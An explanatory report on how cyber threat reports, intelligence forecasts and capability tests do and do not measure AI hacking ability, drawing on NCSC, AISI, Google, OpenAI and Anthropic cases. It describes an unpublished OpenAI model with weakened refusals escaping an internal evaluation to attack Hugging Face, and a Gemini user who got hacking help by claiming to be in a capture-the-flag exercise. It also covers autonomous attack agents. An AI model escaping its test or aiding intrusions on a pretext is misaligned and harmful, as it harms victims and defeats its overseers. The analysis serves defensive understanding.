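# What Cyber Threat Reports Can and Cannot Tell Us About AI Capability

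## What threat reports and capability tests each measure

Government agencies and companies publish cyber threat reports, which describe what attackers have been doing to computer systems or what the writers expect them to do next. Many of these reports now describe attackers who use AI models, mostly the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, and readers often take the reports as evidence of how well the models can hack. Researchers also measure that ability directly by giving a model a system to break into and recording how far it gets. In late 2026 a British agency published both kinds of findings a week apart, and they appear at first to conflict.

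The agency was the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence service GCHQ that advises UK organisations on defending their networks. On 24 November three of its staff published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). They wrote that AI-assisted attacks had shown a "marked rise" since September but that the attackers were exploiting nothing new, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026). On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two OpenAI models broke into a hardened practice network without human help in a test.

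Both statements can be true. In November the NCSC was describing attackers, who were largely running freely available hacking software on what it called "cheap, capable open models" or on access from illegal resellers. Its December statement was about two of the strongest models, which the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced AI, had run with their protections against misuse switched off. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run out of the maker's sight, trail the best models by four to six months, according to AISI figures in *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), a news report by the IT firm KBY Technologies. Even an attacker who got hold of the best model might not use its new capabilities, because someone who can still get in through a flaw that the victim should have fixed last year has little reason to try anything cleverer.

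### Capability, use, uplift and harm

Much of the confusion about AI and hacking comes from running four quantities together.

*Capability* is what a model can do under stated conditions, including how much time and money it gets, which tools it has, and whether its safeguards are on. Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account checks that a model's maker uses to try to stop misuse. *Use* is how often attackers have a model do some of the work, and which work. An attack counts as AI-assisted if a model did any of it, whether or not the attacker needed the help. *Uplift* is how much better an attacker does with a model than without one. *Harm* is what the victims lose, which varies greatly from one break-in to the next. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some of the attacks behind the NCSC's November statement caused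 downtime, while others only left the attacker with a way back in.

An invented example illustrates the difference between what threat reports and capability tests measure. An attacker named Dorn works alone, breaking into small firms, copying their files and demanding money. Each month he tries forty firms, using scripts downloaded from a hackers' forum. He gets into two of them, and each loses about £20,000.

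In March an AI company finishes a model that can break into networks no earlier model could, and keeps it in-house. AI capability has jumped, but Dorn, who has never heard of the model, keeps working the same way.

In June he gets an account with an older chatbot and has it write the scripts he used to download. All forty of his monthly attempts are now AI-assisted, so anyone counting such attacks would see a rise from zero to forty. He still gets into two firms, the same two he would have got into with the forum's scripts, so the chatbot has given him no uplift.

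Then, in September, the police shut the forum down. Dorn still breaks into two firms a month with the chatbot, but without it he would now have no scripts and would break into none. The uplift has therefore risen from zero to two firms a month, even though he uses the same model, makes the same forty attempts and does the same damage. Neither his victims nor the people investigating him could notice any difference, because uplift depends on what he would have done without the chatbot, which nobody can observe.

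In December one of his two victims turns out to handle orders for a chain of pharmacies and to have no backups. It loses £2 million. Dorn did nothing he had not done in November, and the harm is about fifty times greater. (The uplift is still two firms a month. Somebody who measured it in pounds would say that it had grown as well, so it is worth asking of any uplift figure what it is a difference *in*.)

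Something like Dorn's March happened on a large scale in 2026. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates by September, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. British officials saw the large number of newly discovered flaws as a sign that AI was already changing cybersecurity. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that, as of 3 November, experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

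Intelligence analysts tend to use "capability" to mean something an adversary has, which is easily confused with what a model can do. In a May 2025 assessment, the NCSC predicted that AI tools would enhance "threat actors' capability" to exploit flaws. In the November 2026 post, it said that the attackers' tools offered nothing a typical attacker lacked, but also that the software driving those tools brought "an uplift in capability". It meant that attackers were doing familiar things faster, more thoroughly and more cheaply. That is a claim about uplift, and we can learn little from it about the most that any model can do. From here on, "capability" always means the model's capability.

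### The stages of an attack

Breaking into an organisation takes several steps, which security specialists call the attack chain. The attacker first studies the target to learn which of its machines face the internet, what software they run, and who works there. They then look for a weakness and break in, through a software flaw or through an employee who gives away a password. This usually gives them only a foothold, often on a machine of little value, so they look for passwords and connections that lead further in, until they have an account that controls the systems that matter. Finally, they steal data or cause damage.

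The order is less tidy in practice. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines penetration testing, in which specialists break into a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. It points out that a password or a newly discovered service both confirms one weakness and opens up further lines of attack, so a tester repeats the same steps many times.

Attackers can use a model at almost any of these steps. According to a summary by ISMS.online, a vendor of compliance software, the NCSC said in 2025 that attackers were already using AI to study targets, find and exploit flaws, deceive people, write basic malicious software and extract data. But help at one step may help little overall if the attacker gets stuck at the next. If an attack has four steps and the attacker has an independent 50% chance of completing each, one attempt in sixteen succeeds. A model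 that makes the first step certain raises that to one in eight. Even if a model makes the first three steps certain, half of all attempts still fail at the fourth. Yu and colleagues saw something similar when they let an AI agent work alone. It outscored the average unaided human tester but never got from the outer network into the inner one.

The weaknesses that attackers exploit differ in what they reveal about a model. A *known vulnerability* is a disclosed software flaw that usually has a fix, though some systems lack it. Once the flaw is disclosed, owners have to install the fix before attackers use the same information to exploit it. A *zero-day* is a flaw that has no fix yet, so even careful owners are exposed. Many break-ins require no software flaw, only a forgotten login key or a service left open to the internet.

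Finding a zero-day is much stronger evidence of capability than exploiting a known vulnerability, because the model cannot look up the answer. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models behind the December announcement, found zero-days in browsers and operating systems during testing. The absence of AI-found zero-days from a threat report is weak evidence about what models can find, because attackers seldom need zero-days while so many known vulnerabilities remain unpatched, and a zero-day used carefully is among the attacks victims are least likely to notice.

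### Attributing an attack to a group and to AI

Investigators usually use "attribution" to mean working out who carried out an attack. The NCSC's chief executive, for example, blamed hostile states for three quarters of attacks on UK infrastructure (*Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the London defence think tank RUSI). Deciding whether an AI model did some of the work is a separate judgement, and an investigator can get one right while knowing nothing about the other.

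In November, the NCSC named Artex as the most prominent of the *agentic attack frameworks*, programs that let a model run hacking tools in a loop with little human direction. According to Martin, the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex. Someone who recognises its traces on a victim's machines therefore has good reason to think that a model ran much of the attack, but is hardly any closer to knowing who started it.

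In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had carried out an incident on its systems from start to finish. According to Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity*, OpenAI disclosed only afterwards that the incident involved one of its own unpublished models, which it had been running with weakened refusals in an internal evaluation. Hugging Face was right that an AI was responsible, but on OpenAI's account the intruder had escaped from a company's test, and no criminal or spy was behind it.

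It can also be hard to identify which model was used. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a US research organisation, observed one model continuing from the progress a different model had made on the same target. They expect this behaviour to complicate attribution further.

### Who produces the evidence, and why

National agencies write to get organisations to defend themselves. The NCSC subtitled its November post "How to protect your organisation", and its *Cyber chief* (2026), which launched its annual review the same month, called for urgent investment in resilience. NCSC New Zealand's June guidance, *Frontier AI* (2026), is addressed to network defenders. Measuring models is not part of that job. A hospital should install fixes faster whether attackers have a better model or more attackers are using an old one,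 so an agency can give that advice without establishing which is true. An agency also has more to lose from failing to give a warning than from giving one early, which probably inclines it to warn on thin evidence.

Security firms sell protection and investigate break-ins for their customers, and they publish their findings partly to inform and partly to attract business. In July 2026, one such firm, Sysdig, documented what Cisco describes as the first fully autonomous operation using ransomware, software that locks a victim's files for money. Such a report can be accurate and valuable, but being first to describe a new kind of attack is also good marketing, so readers have reason to check what the firm means by "first" and "autonomous".

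AI companies produce two kinds of evidence. They report on misuse of their services, using provider logs, which are their records of accounts, prompts and outputs. They also test their models to learn what precautions a release needs; Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has used hacking competitions as one such test. Companies have an interest in showing that they catch abusers, and perhaps in making their models look powerful, though they sometimes publish unflattering findings. According to a round-up by ICAEW, the English accountancy institute, in late 2025 Google judged that the AI tools attackers were trying out did not work especially well, and Anthropic admitted that its chatbot had made up usernames and passwords.

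Government testing institutes exist to measure models. AISI has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the institute consulted the NCSC when it built the practice network behind the December announcement. Private evaluators do similar work for AI companies. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which OpenAI's model had to attack current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws.

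Capability tests come in three main forms. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a person or model solves a self-contained hacking puzzle and proves it by submitting a hidden piece of text, the flag. A cyber range is a simulated network that a person or model must attack over many steps, usually without human defenders. In a trial with human participants, researchers give only some of them an AI model, set everyone the same hacking tasks and compare the results.

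Only the human trial measures uplift. AISI's December result concerns capability alone, because AISI did not test how much the two OpenAI models could help a human attacker (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). But trials with people are slow, and models change while the trials run. At AISI's request, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues tested 157 people on a set of challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), published in May, reported mostly insignificant uplift from 2025 models. By late June, Sperisen and colleagues had reported that newer AI agents solved every one of the same challenges in under an hour each, with almost no human guidance.

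## How a national cyber agency reaches a judgement about AI

Tests and trials measure models that already exist, so British ministers rely on intelligence analysts to forecast what attackers will be doing with AI in two years. These analysts use both secret and public information and publish little beyond their conclusions. At the NCSC, a team called NCSC Assessment does this work. In November 2026 it published *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, a forecast to 2028. It had published similar forecasts in January 2024 and May 2025.

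### What the analysts work from

According to the assessment's method statement, the team combines classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic material and open sources, and consults experts in government, industry and partner countries. The statement gives no examples, but it is fairly easy to guess what each source could contribute on AI. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, which intercepts communications, so its analysts may be able to read a hacking group's internal messages about the models it uses. Security firms can describe the malicious software they find on customers' machines, and AI companies can describe the accounts they have banned. Academics publish tests of models. Open sources include criminals' forum posts, newspaper stories and, presumably, other organisations' threat reports.

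The NCSC also learns from the attacks it helps to deal with. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the agency's teams had handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations around it in the year to May 2026. Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, said that it was regularly stopping breaches "before their intent becomes clear". When the agency stops a breach that early, its analysts can record the tools the intruder used but have to infer what the intruder wanted.

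Turning all this into a forecast takes judgement, because no formula exists for combining evidence as different as an intercepted message and an academic paper. In an invented example, analysts want to know whether criminals will soon use malware that calls on a language model to rewrite itself as it spreads. In an intercepted chat, a gang member boasts of having built some. A security firm has found such a program, but it crashed whenever the firm ran it. A university group has made one work in a laboratory.

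Each piece of evidence has a less alarming explanation. The gang member may be trying to sell something. The program that crashed may be an early version of the university's that a student uploaded somewhere, which would leave the analysts with two pieces of evidence instead of three. They argue about this, decide that criminals will probably manage it within two years, and write one sentence: "It is likely that criminals will use self-rewriting malware by 2028." The agency publishes that sentence but not the chat or the analysts' arguments.

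### The probability yardstick

The word "likely" in that sentence has a fixed meaning. NCSC Assessment belongs to a cross-government profession of intelligence analysts. The office that leads the profession, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), sets common standards, including the probability yardstick, a list of seven phrases that each stand for a range of probability. According to the NCSC's May 2025 forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, its analysts use the yardstick for every assessment, judgement or prediction they make.

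| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

Intelligence services adopted scales like this because analysts who agree on a phrase may disagree about what it means. In 1951, American analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent of the CIA later asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

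Some of the phrases can still mislead a reader who has not seen the table. "Realistic possibility" means nearly even odds, though it sounds less likely than that. When well-calibrated analysts make ten "highly likely" judgements, one or two should turn out wrong. Whether a single judgement turns out right or wrong is therefore weak evidence of how reliable the analysts are.

Analysts can also justify a stronger probability phrase by claiming less. The six key judgements of May 2025 contain seven probability phrases, and five of them are "almost certainly". Most of those five accompany broad claims, such as that AI will continue to make parts of an intrusion more efficient. This also makes forecasts hard to compare. In 2025 the analysts wrote that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities. RUSI reported that in a 2026 lecture Horne gave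 the agency's view that by 2028 attackers would *likely* use AI to exploit such flaws in old technology at scale. The later claim is more demanding, since it requires attackers to do a particular thing on a large scale, so it deserves a lower probability even if the NCSC is as worried as before.

Probability is also different from confidence, which is an analyst's view of how good the evidence behind an estimate is. Someone who has watched a coin land ten thousand times, half of them heads, will put the chance of heads on the next throw at 50%, and so will someone who has just found the coin on the pavement. If the next eight throws all come up heads, the first person will barely change their estimate, but the second should start to wonder whether the coin is fair.

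Confidence matters a great deal in forecasts about AI. If analysts think an attack is "highly likely" because they have spent years watching the gang planning it, a new model should hardly change their estimate. But the estimate may be out of date within weeks if it depends on a guess about how fast models will improve. Analysts can publish a confidence level alongside a probability, often as high, moderate or low. The NCSC's May 2025 forecast gave none. It warned that AI was changing fast and that "technical surprise is likely", so readers knew that some of the forecast might be wrong, but not which judgements were the least certain.

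### The judgements to 2028

The press took the NCSC's judgements to 2028 from its annual review, which came out on 3 November, the same month as the assessment. The general picture in them is one of more attacks of a familiar kind. In the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the review, the agency judged that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally and highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. (On the yardstick, "unlikely" leaves a 25–35% chance that AI *does* fundamentally change what attackers want, which would be a startling thing for the NCSC to believe. Perhaps it does believe it. Or perhaps whoever wrote the sentence was using the word in its everyday sense.)

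#### Ransomware against infrastructure

In a judgement that made the headlines, the NCSC said it was highly likely that at least one ransomware attack on the country's critical infrastructure would involve AI-powered malware by 2028 (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). It did not specify a group or country, though criminals carry out most ransomware attacks.

Most of what this forecast describes has already happened. The NCSC's *Risk facing UK widely underestimated*, a press release from December 2024, describes a ransomware attack on Synnovis, a supplier to the National Health Service, that had a significant impact. The British definition of critical infrastructure includes energy, transport, defence, food, health and finance. This is so broad that somebody will almost certainly attack part of it with ransomware by 2028, with or without AI. It is uncertain whether the malware in at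 least one of the attacks will be AI-powered.

One is not many. Suppose that criminals carry out forty ransomware attacks on British infrastructure in the period, and that each has an independent 5% chance of involving AI-powered malware. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%, which falls within "highly likely". Yet on average thirty-eight of the forty attacks would involve no such malware. (The forty and the 5% are made up. The NCSC has not said how many attacks it expects.)

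Whether the forecast comes true also depends on what "AI-powered" means. Malware that queries a model while it runs would count under any definition, but malware that a criminal wrote with a chatbot's help and that runs like any other program would count only under a broad one. Under that broad definition, the forecast may have come true before the NCSC made it, because the agency thought in 2025 that attackers were almost certainly already using AI to write basic malware. Under either definition, a mediocre model would be enough, since the forecast does not require the AI to have made the attack more effective. The forecast is therefore of very little use for predicting how capable models will be in 2028.

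The stated probability changed as the news spread. The NCSC headlined its own press release "UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years", without "highly likely". The Associated Press story, published by ABC News as *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), has "will face" in the headline and "will likely face" in the first sentence. The Reuters story, published by The Straits Times as *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), gives the correct phrase, but only in its fifth paragraph. By the yardstick, these versions put the chance at anything from 55% to 100%. Several also left out ransomware, which turned a forecast about one type of crime into one about AI attacks in general.

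#### China and other states

In one of two further judgements about governments, quoted by Constantin, the NCSC said that China, Russia and other states will highly likely "routinely use AI cyber" for their geopolitical goals by 2028. "Routinely" describes how often states use AI, not how capable the AI is. A state whose hackers edit phishing emails with a chatbot every day is using AI routinely.

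The annual review includes a detailed case study of an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025, which the UK and the EU blamed on a unit of Russia's FSB security service. The attack could have cut off power to 500,000 people if it had worked. The case is good evidence that Russia is willing to attack infrastructure, but as the press described it, it doesn't show whether Russia uses AI to do so.

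The other judgement is about China. In the speech that launched the review, Horne said "We know that China highly likely has the intent" to use AI against British infrastructure and other strategic targets, and called it the state "best positioned" to do so. On the yardstick, "highly likely" means a probability of 80–90%, so "we know" is an odd way to introduce it. That probability applies to China's intent. "Best positioned" is a ranking with no probability or date attached, and it would be true if China were far ahead of Russia and Iran, barely ahead of them, or if all three were rather bad at using AI this way. In its opening sentence, The Straits Times called China "likely the best equipped", which applies the uncertainty to the ranking and leaves out the intent.

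The public can check some of the evidence about intent. In February 2024 the NCSC co-signed an advisory about observed intrusions into American critical infrastructure by Volt Typhoon, a group that the US and its allies say works for the Chinese state. But the advisory is older than the AI tools that the 2026 judgement is about, and it doesn't show how well placed China is to use them.

#### Skilled attackers and new flaws

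Constantin also reported that the NCSC was "almost certain" that AI will act as a force multiplier for skilled attackers. "Force multiplier" is a military term for something that makes an existing force more effective, so this is a claim about uplift to people who can already hack. It does not include a number, so it covers both an attacker who works 10% faster and one who does the work of fifty people.

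The NCSC had written in 2025 that skilled people would need to stay involved in advanced attacks until 2027. In the test behind its December 2026 announcement, four weeks after the annual review, the two OpenAI models needed no skilled people. This does not refute the force-multiplier judgement, because a model can manage alone in a laboratory while real attackers still need experts to choose targets and deal with defenders. It would be useful to know whether the analysts had models that strong in mind when they made their forecast.

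According to ABC News, the NCSC also thinks attackers are more likely to use AI to enhance and scale up existing methods than to find new vulnerabilities. AI can find important new vulnerabilities. In the previous week, governments and companies had been rushing out fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with AI's help in PHP, a programming language behind some 70% of the world's websites. The NCSC was forecasting how attackers would choose to use AI, so its judgement doesn't mean that AI is bad at finding new flaws.

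### How other agencies write about the threat

Like the NCSC, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security belongs to its country's signals intelligence agency, draws on classified and public sources, and ties its phrases for likelihood to a probability scale. But its *National Cyber Threat Assessment 2025–2026* uses "we assess" or "we judge" to mark the analysts' own conclusions, and supports many factual statements with endnotes to public sources. Readers can follow a note to find out whether a statement about AI rests on a court case, an academic experiment or a company's blog post, though they still cannot see the classified evidence.

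The FBI's technical alerts, by contrast, typically describe what investigators have seen in recent attacks: the addresses the attackers connected from, the files they left behind, and the methods they used. Thousands of companies can check at least part of an alert by searching their own records for the same traces. Such alerts are better evidence of what attackers are using than forecasts are. The FBI's warning about Artex, for example, concerned a tool that attackers already had. But a list of traces doesn't include a forecast, and it seldom shows how much of the work the AI model did or how well it did it.

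Some official writing about AI is simpler still. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* says that frontier AI can find software vulnerabilities efficiently, and that malicious actors "will also be able to" exploit them faster and at greater scale than ever before. That prediction includes no probability, date or particular attacker, so nobody could score it as a forecast. This is probably fine for general guidance.

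The NCSC writes in more than one of these styles. It co-signs technical advisories, such as the one on Volt Typhoon, and publishes general guidance. Its forecasts extend furthest into the future, and it publishes the least evidence for them.

### Should outsiders trust judgements with secret sources?

The main reason to trust the NCSC's judgements is that it has evidence nobody outside government can see, including GCHQ's intelligence. In the year to August 2026 it also received 1,831 reports of attacks, many of which the victims would never have made public, and its Early Warning service alerted 8,500 organisations to signs of a suspected compromise, according to Constantin. Security firms mostly see their own customers and AI companies mostly see their own users, but the NCSC can compare their accounts with each other and with intercepted material. Its analysts are trained to weigh unreliable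 sources, and colleagues elsewhere in government can challenge their conclusions.

The NCSC also has a good reason for secrecy. If it revealed that it knew which model a gang was using, the gang might realise that somebody was reading its messages. The gang would then change how it communicated, and next year's assessment would be worse.

Publishing conclusions while withholding the evidence has gone wrong in Britain before. In 2002 the government issued a dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, most of which turned out not to exist. The people behind it were trained and had access to the intelligence. Lord Butler's official review concluded in 2004 that the dossier's language may have given readers the impression of fuller and firmer intelligence than there was. In response, the government created the post of professional head for intelligence analysts, so the standards that NCSC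 Assessment now follows are partly an attempt to avoid a repeat. Under these standards, analysts must state how probable they think something is, but the public still can't see the reasons for their judgements.

A reader who sees "highly likely" in a forecast about AI cannot tell whether the NCSC has intercepted a gang's plans or its analysts have only read public blog posts. This creates a risk of counting the same evidence more than once. For example, an AI company might publish a report about a group misusing its model, which the NCSC and a partner agency abroad both take into account as industry knowledge. A journalist might then write that two governments and a leading AI company agree about the danger, when all three are relying on a single observation.

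Secrecy also explains only part of the missing evidence. The NCSC could cite academic papers and other open sources without putting anybody at risk, as the Canadians do. In its May 2025 assessment, the NCSC linked only to its own publications and named no AI model, incident or outside study. When the cabinet minister Pat McFadden launched it, he said that the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", as Tech Monitor reported. Readers could not know what, if anything, officials had taken out first.

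The absence of model names is a particular problem for readers who want to learn about capability. In 2025 the analysts expected most attackers to rely on commercial and open-source models. That forecast could be right in every year up to 2027 and still describe very different levels of danger, because the models anyone can download in late 2026 are much stronger than those of early 2025. The NCSC could have named a few models as examples without exposing any sources, and readers could then have looked up their test results and worked out what the analysts were assuming.

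Secrecy also makes disputes hard to settle. Guo and Li (2026), in *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, called the judgement about routine state use groundless. They quoted Xiao Xinguang of the Chinese security company Antiy, who said that Western countries were the ones turning advanced AI into a weapon. They also cited a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency to use its Mythos model in offensive operations. *Global Times* is not a neutral source on accusations against the Chinese government, and the argument about Western countries doesn't address Horne's claim, which was about threats to Britain. Even if the US is well ahead of China in offensive AI, China could still be the best placed of the states that might attack British infrastructure.

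The charge of "groundless" is harder to answer. The NCSC presumably has evidence, but it can't show it to *Global Times* without also showing it to the people it is watching. Outsiders therefore have to choose between the British claim and the Chinese denial based mostly on whom they already trusted.

Secret intelligence can reveal a great deal about what a particular government or gang wants and is doing, because spies try to uncover what such groups hide. It is much less useful for learning what an AI model can do. The best way to learn that is to run the model, and AISI and the AI companies do this and publish many of their results. An outsider therefore has better reason to defer to the NCSC about China's intentions than about how powerful attackers' AI will be in 2028, unless AISI or the companies have shown the NCSC's analysts unpublished test results. That may well happen, given how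 closely the NCSC works with both, but readers can't tell from the published judgements.

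## What AI companies and security firms can see of attackers' use

AI companies and security firms publish far more of their evidence than the NCSC does. Their reports often include some of the attackers' prompts and code, and the names of the groups involved. But each organisation sees only part of an attack, and its view of how attackers use AI depends heavily on which part it sees.

### Three views of an attack

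An AI company's provider logs are most informative about preparation, when an attacker is researching a target, drafting a phishing email or trying to get a script to work. If the attacker has connected the model to hacking tools, the company can also follow the break-in, because the model issues the commands and receives the results. But if the attacker copies an answer out of the chat window, the company usually can't tell whether anyone tried it or whether it worked.

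Sometimes a company can see what attackers do after using its model. Google's February *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes an unidentified group that used Gemini, Google's main model, to look for email addresses and login details. Shortly afterwards, Google's analysts saw the group target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign. The report also describes a group based in China that compiled information on people in Pakistan. The analysts saw no attack that followed directly from this research, but the group soon added similar Pakistani targets to its campaign. In both cases, a company that couldn't see anyone's email might have seen only the questions the groups asked its model.

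Attackers can also give away more in a prompt than they intend. Google's November *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes how an Iranian state group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key. Google used these to disrupt the group's campaign. But a log doesn't always show that the user is an attacker. When Gemini refused to help a China-linked user find weaknesses in a system they had already broken into, the user claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, and Gemini helped. Google pointed out that the same prompts from a real contestant would have been harmless.

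Security firms collect malicious files from customers' machines and record the connections that attackers make to computers across the internet. Sophos, for example, has data from more than 625,000 customers, according to its *AI Security 2026* (2026). This evidence best covers the middle of an attack, when the attacker delivers their tools and tries to get in. It rarely reveals how the attacker chose the target or wrote the tools, and the firm can follow the attacker after that only if it also has software running inside the victim's network.

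Counting collected files can overstate attackers' success. Within days of the October fixes for the two PHP flaws, hundreds of supposed exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) appeared. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that most of them didn't work and had probably come from AI models. A firm counting those files would have recorded many AI-assisted attack tools, even though they may have led to very few break-ins.

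Incident responders, the investigators a victim calls after a break-in, see the later stages of an attack. They can often work out from records on the victim's machines how the attacker moved through the network and which passwords and data were stolen. They don't normally see the attacker's research or the attacks that failed elsewhere. They also seldom see the attacker's prompts, which stay on the attacker's computer and in the AI company's logs.

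ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes an exception from the second quarter of 2026. A criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and ran a team of AI agents from there, which harvested thousands of other people's login details in under six hours. Google later described the agents' instructions, which investigators could presumably recover because the attacker had set up the agents on the victim's systems.

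### From "productivity gains" to "autonomous attacks"

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) has all three kinds of evidence, because it works with the teams that run Gemini and with Google's incident response firm, Mandiant. Its reports therefore let readers follow one well-placed organisation's view over almost two years.

The first, Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, came out in January 2025. TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* reported that state-backed groups from more than 20 countries had tried to misuse Gemini but had not managed to find new techniques or vulnerabilities with it. Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence work, later summed up the finding by writing that attackers had until then been using Gemini "mostly for productivity gains".

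In November 2025, Google reported that attackers were "no longer" using AI just for productivity and were deploying malware that called a language model while it ran. But Google classed two of its five examples as experimental, and later in the same report it described one suspected Chinese group's use of Gemini as productivity. At least part of the apparent change came from looking at different evidence, since in January Google had mostly described what people typed into Gemini, while the November headline was based on malware samples.

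As of February 2026, Google had still not seen state-backed groups achieve "breakthrough capabilities". It said its understanding had improved because it had begun to find links between misuse of Gemini and real operations.

In May, Google's next *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) introduced the phrase "industrial-scale". It reported that a North Korean group had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities, and that criminals had planned a mass attack using a zero-day that Google believed they had developed with AI. Other attackers had automated the opening of premium accounts with AI companies. But Google also wrote that attackers most often used models as ordinary people do, for research and troubleshooting. It gave no count of AI-assisted attacks, so "industrial-scale" is best read as describing volume and organisation.

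In September, GTIG's chief analyst, John Hultquist, said "we can assume" all attackers were using AI in some capacity. This may well be true, but it is an assumption. According to SecurityBrief Asia, Google described the shift towards autonomy as incremental and had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets.

Two months later, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reported that GTIG had found a system called exploit_agent on a server that an attacker had left exposed to the internet. Whenever a developer fixed a flaw in popular web software, the system compared the old and new code, identified the flaw, wrote an exploit for it and launched the exploit automatically. Google announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived".

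The server gave Google an unusually complete view, from the attacker's tools to the stolen data. But the server also held ordinary scripts for guessing passwords, so some of the data may have come from break-ins that did not involve exploit_agent. Google did not disclose how many organisations the attacker had broken into using the system, as Matthews (2026) noted in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*.

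Google's claim, like Sysdig's about ransomware, depends on what "autonomous" and "first" mean. Mancini (2026) reported in The Hill that Google placed the threat at "Stage 5" on its scale, at which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Google also said that there was no human in the loop. Both can be true if a person sets up the system and then leaves it running. Sysdig's case dates from July, so each firm seems to have used "first" to mean the first case it had seen itself that met its own definition.

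So had the attackers changed, or the models, or Google's view? The models certainly improved over those two years. Google's view changed too, as it added new kinds of evidence and got better at connecting them. The strongest reason to think that attackers also changed is the difference between May and November 2026. By May, Google was already combining Gemini's logs, Mandiant's investigations and its own research, so a new source of evidence can't explain what it found in November. (Luck might explain some of it, since much depended on one careless attacker's server.)

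Investigators can count the zero-days that attackers exploit without having to recognise whether AI was involved. Otto reports that Google recorded 22 in August 2026. Earlier in the year, the monthly count was 11, and in 2025 it averaged eight. Better detection of AI can't account for the rise, but investigators can't tell from the count whether AI caused it, and a single month could be a fluke.

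### OpenAI and Microsoft on new abilities

In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft pooled what they could see and reported on five state-linked groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Microsoft had been tracking the groups' hacking, and OpenAI closed the accounts it connected with them. OpenAI concluded that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what the groups could already get from ordinary tools. Microsoft had seen no particularly novel techniques and no significant attacks that used "the LLMs we monitor closely". Many people who repeated the finding about attacks left out the sensible qualification that it covered only those models.

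OpenAI was still reaching a similar conclusion in October 2025, by which time it had disrupted more than 40 networks, including propaganda campaigns and scams. It wrote that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" without gaining new offensive abilities from its models.

This finding covers only the attackers OpenAI caught, who were using models with safeguards on. Helping attackers move faster is still uplift, and AISI's December 2026 test showed that newer OpenAI models can do much more with their safeguards off.

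Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report*, also from October 2025, was more alarming. It stated that 54% of people clicked on links in AI-automated phishing emails, against 12% for standard ones. The same two figures appear in a 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues, who sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. This suggests that Microsoft's figures came from the experiment rather than from observing attackers. Emails written by human experts also achieved 54% in the experiment.

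### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The most discussed case from any company's logs appears in Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic had noticed suspicious activity on its service in mid-September. Over the next ten days, it worked out the extent of the operation, banned the accounts and notified affected organisations. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002.

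The group aimed at about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. The people running it chose the targets and built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so that Claude could operate hacking tools directly. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later analysis, explained that most of this setup was standard. The group ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, an operating system that security testers use, and connected it to open-source testing tools.

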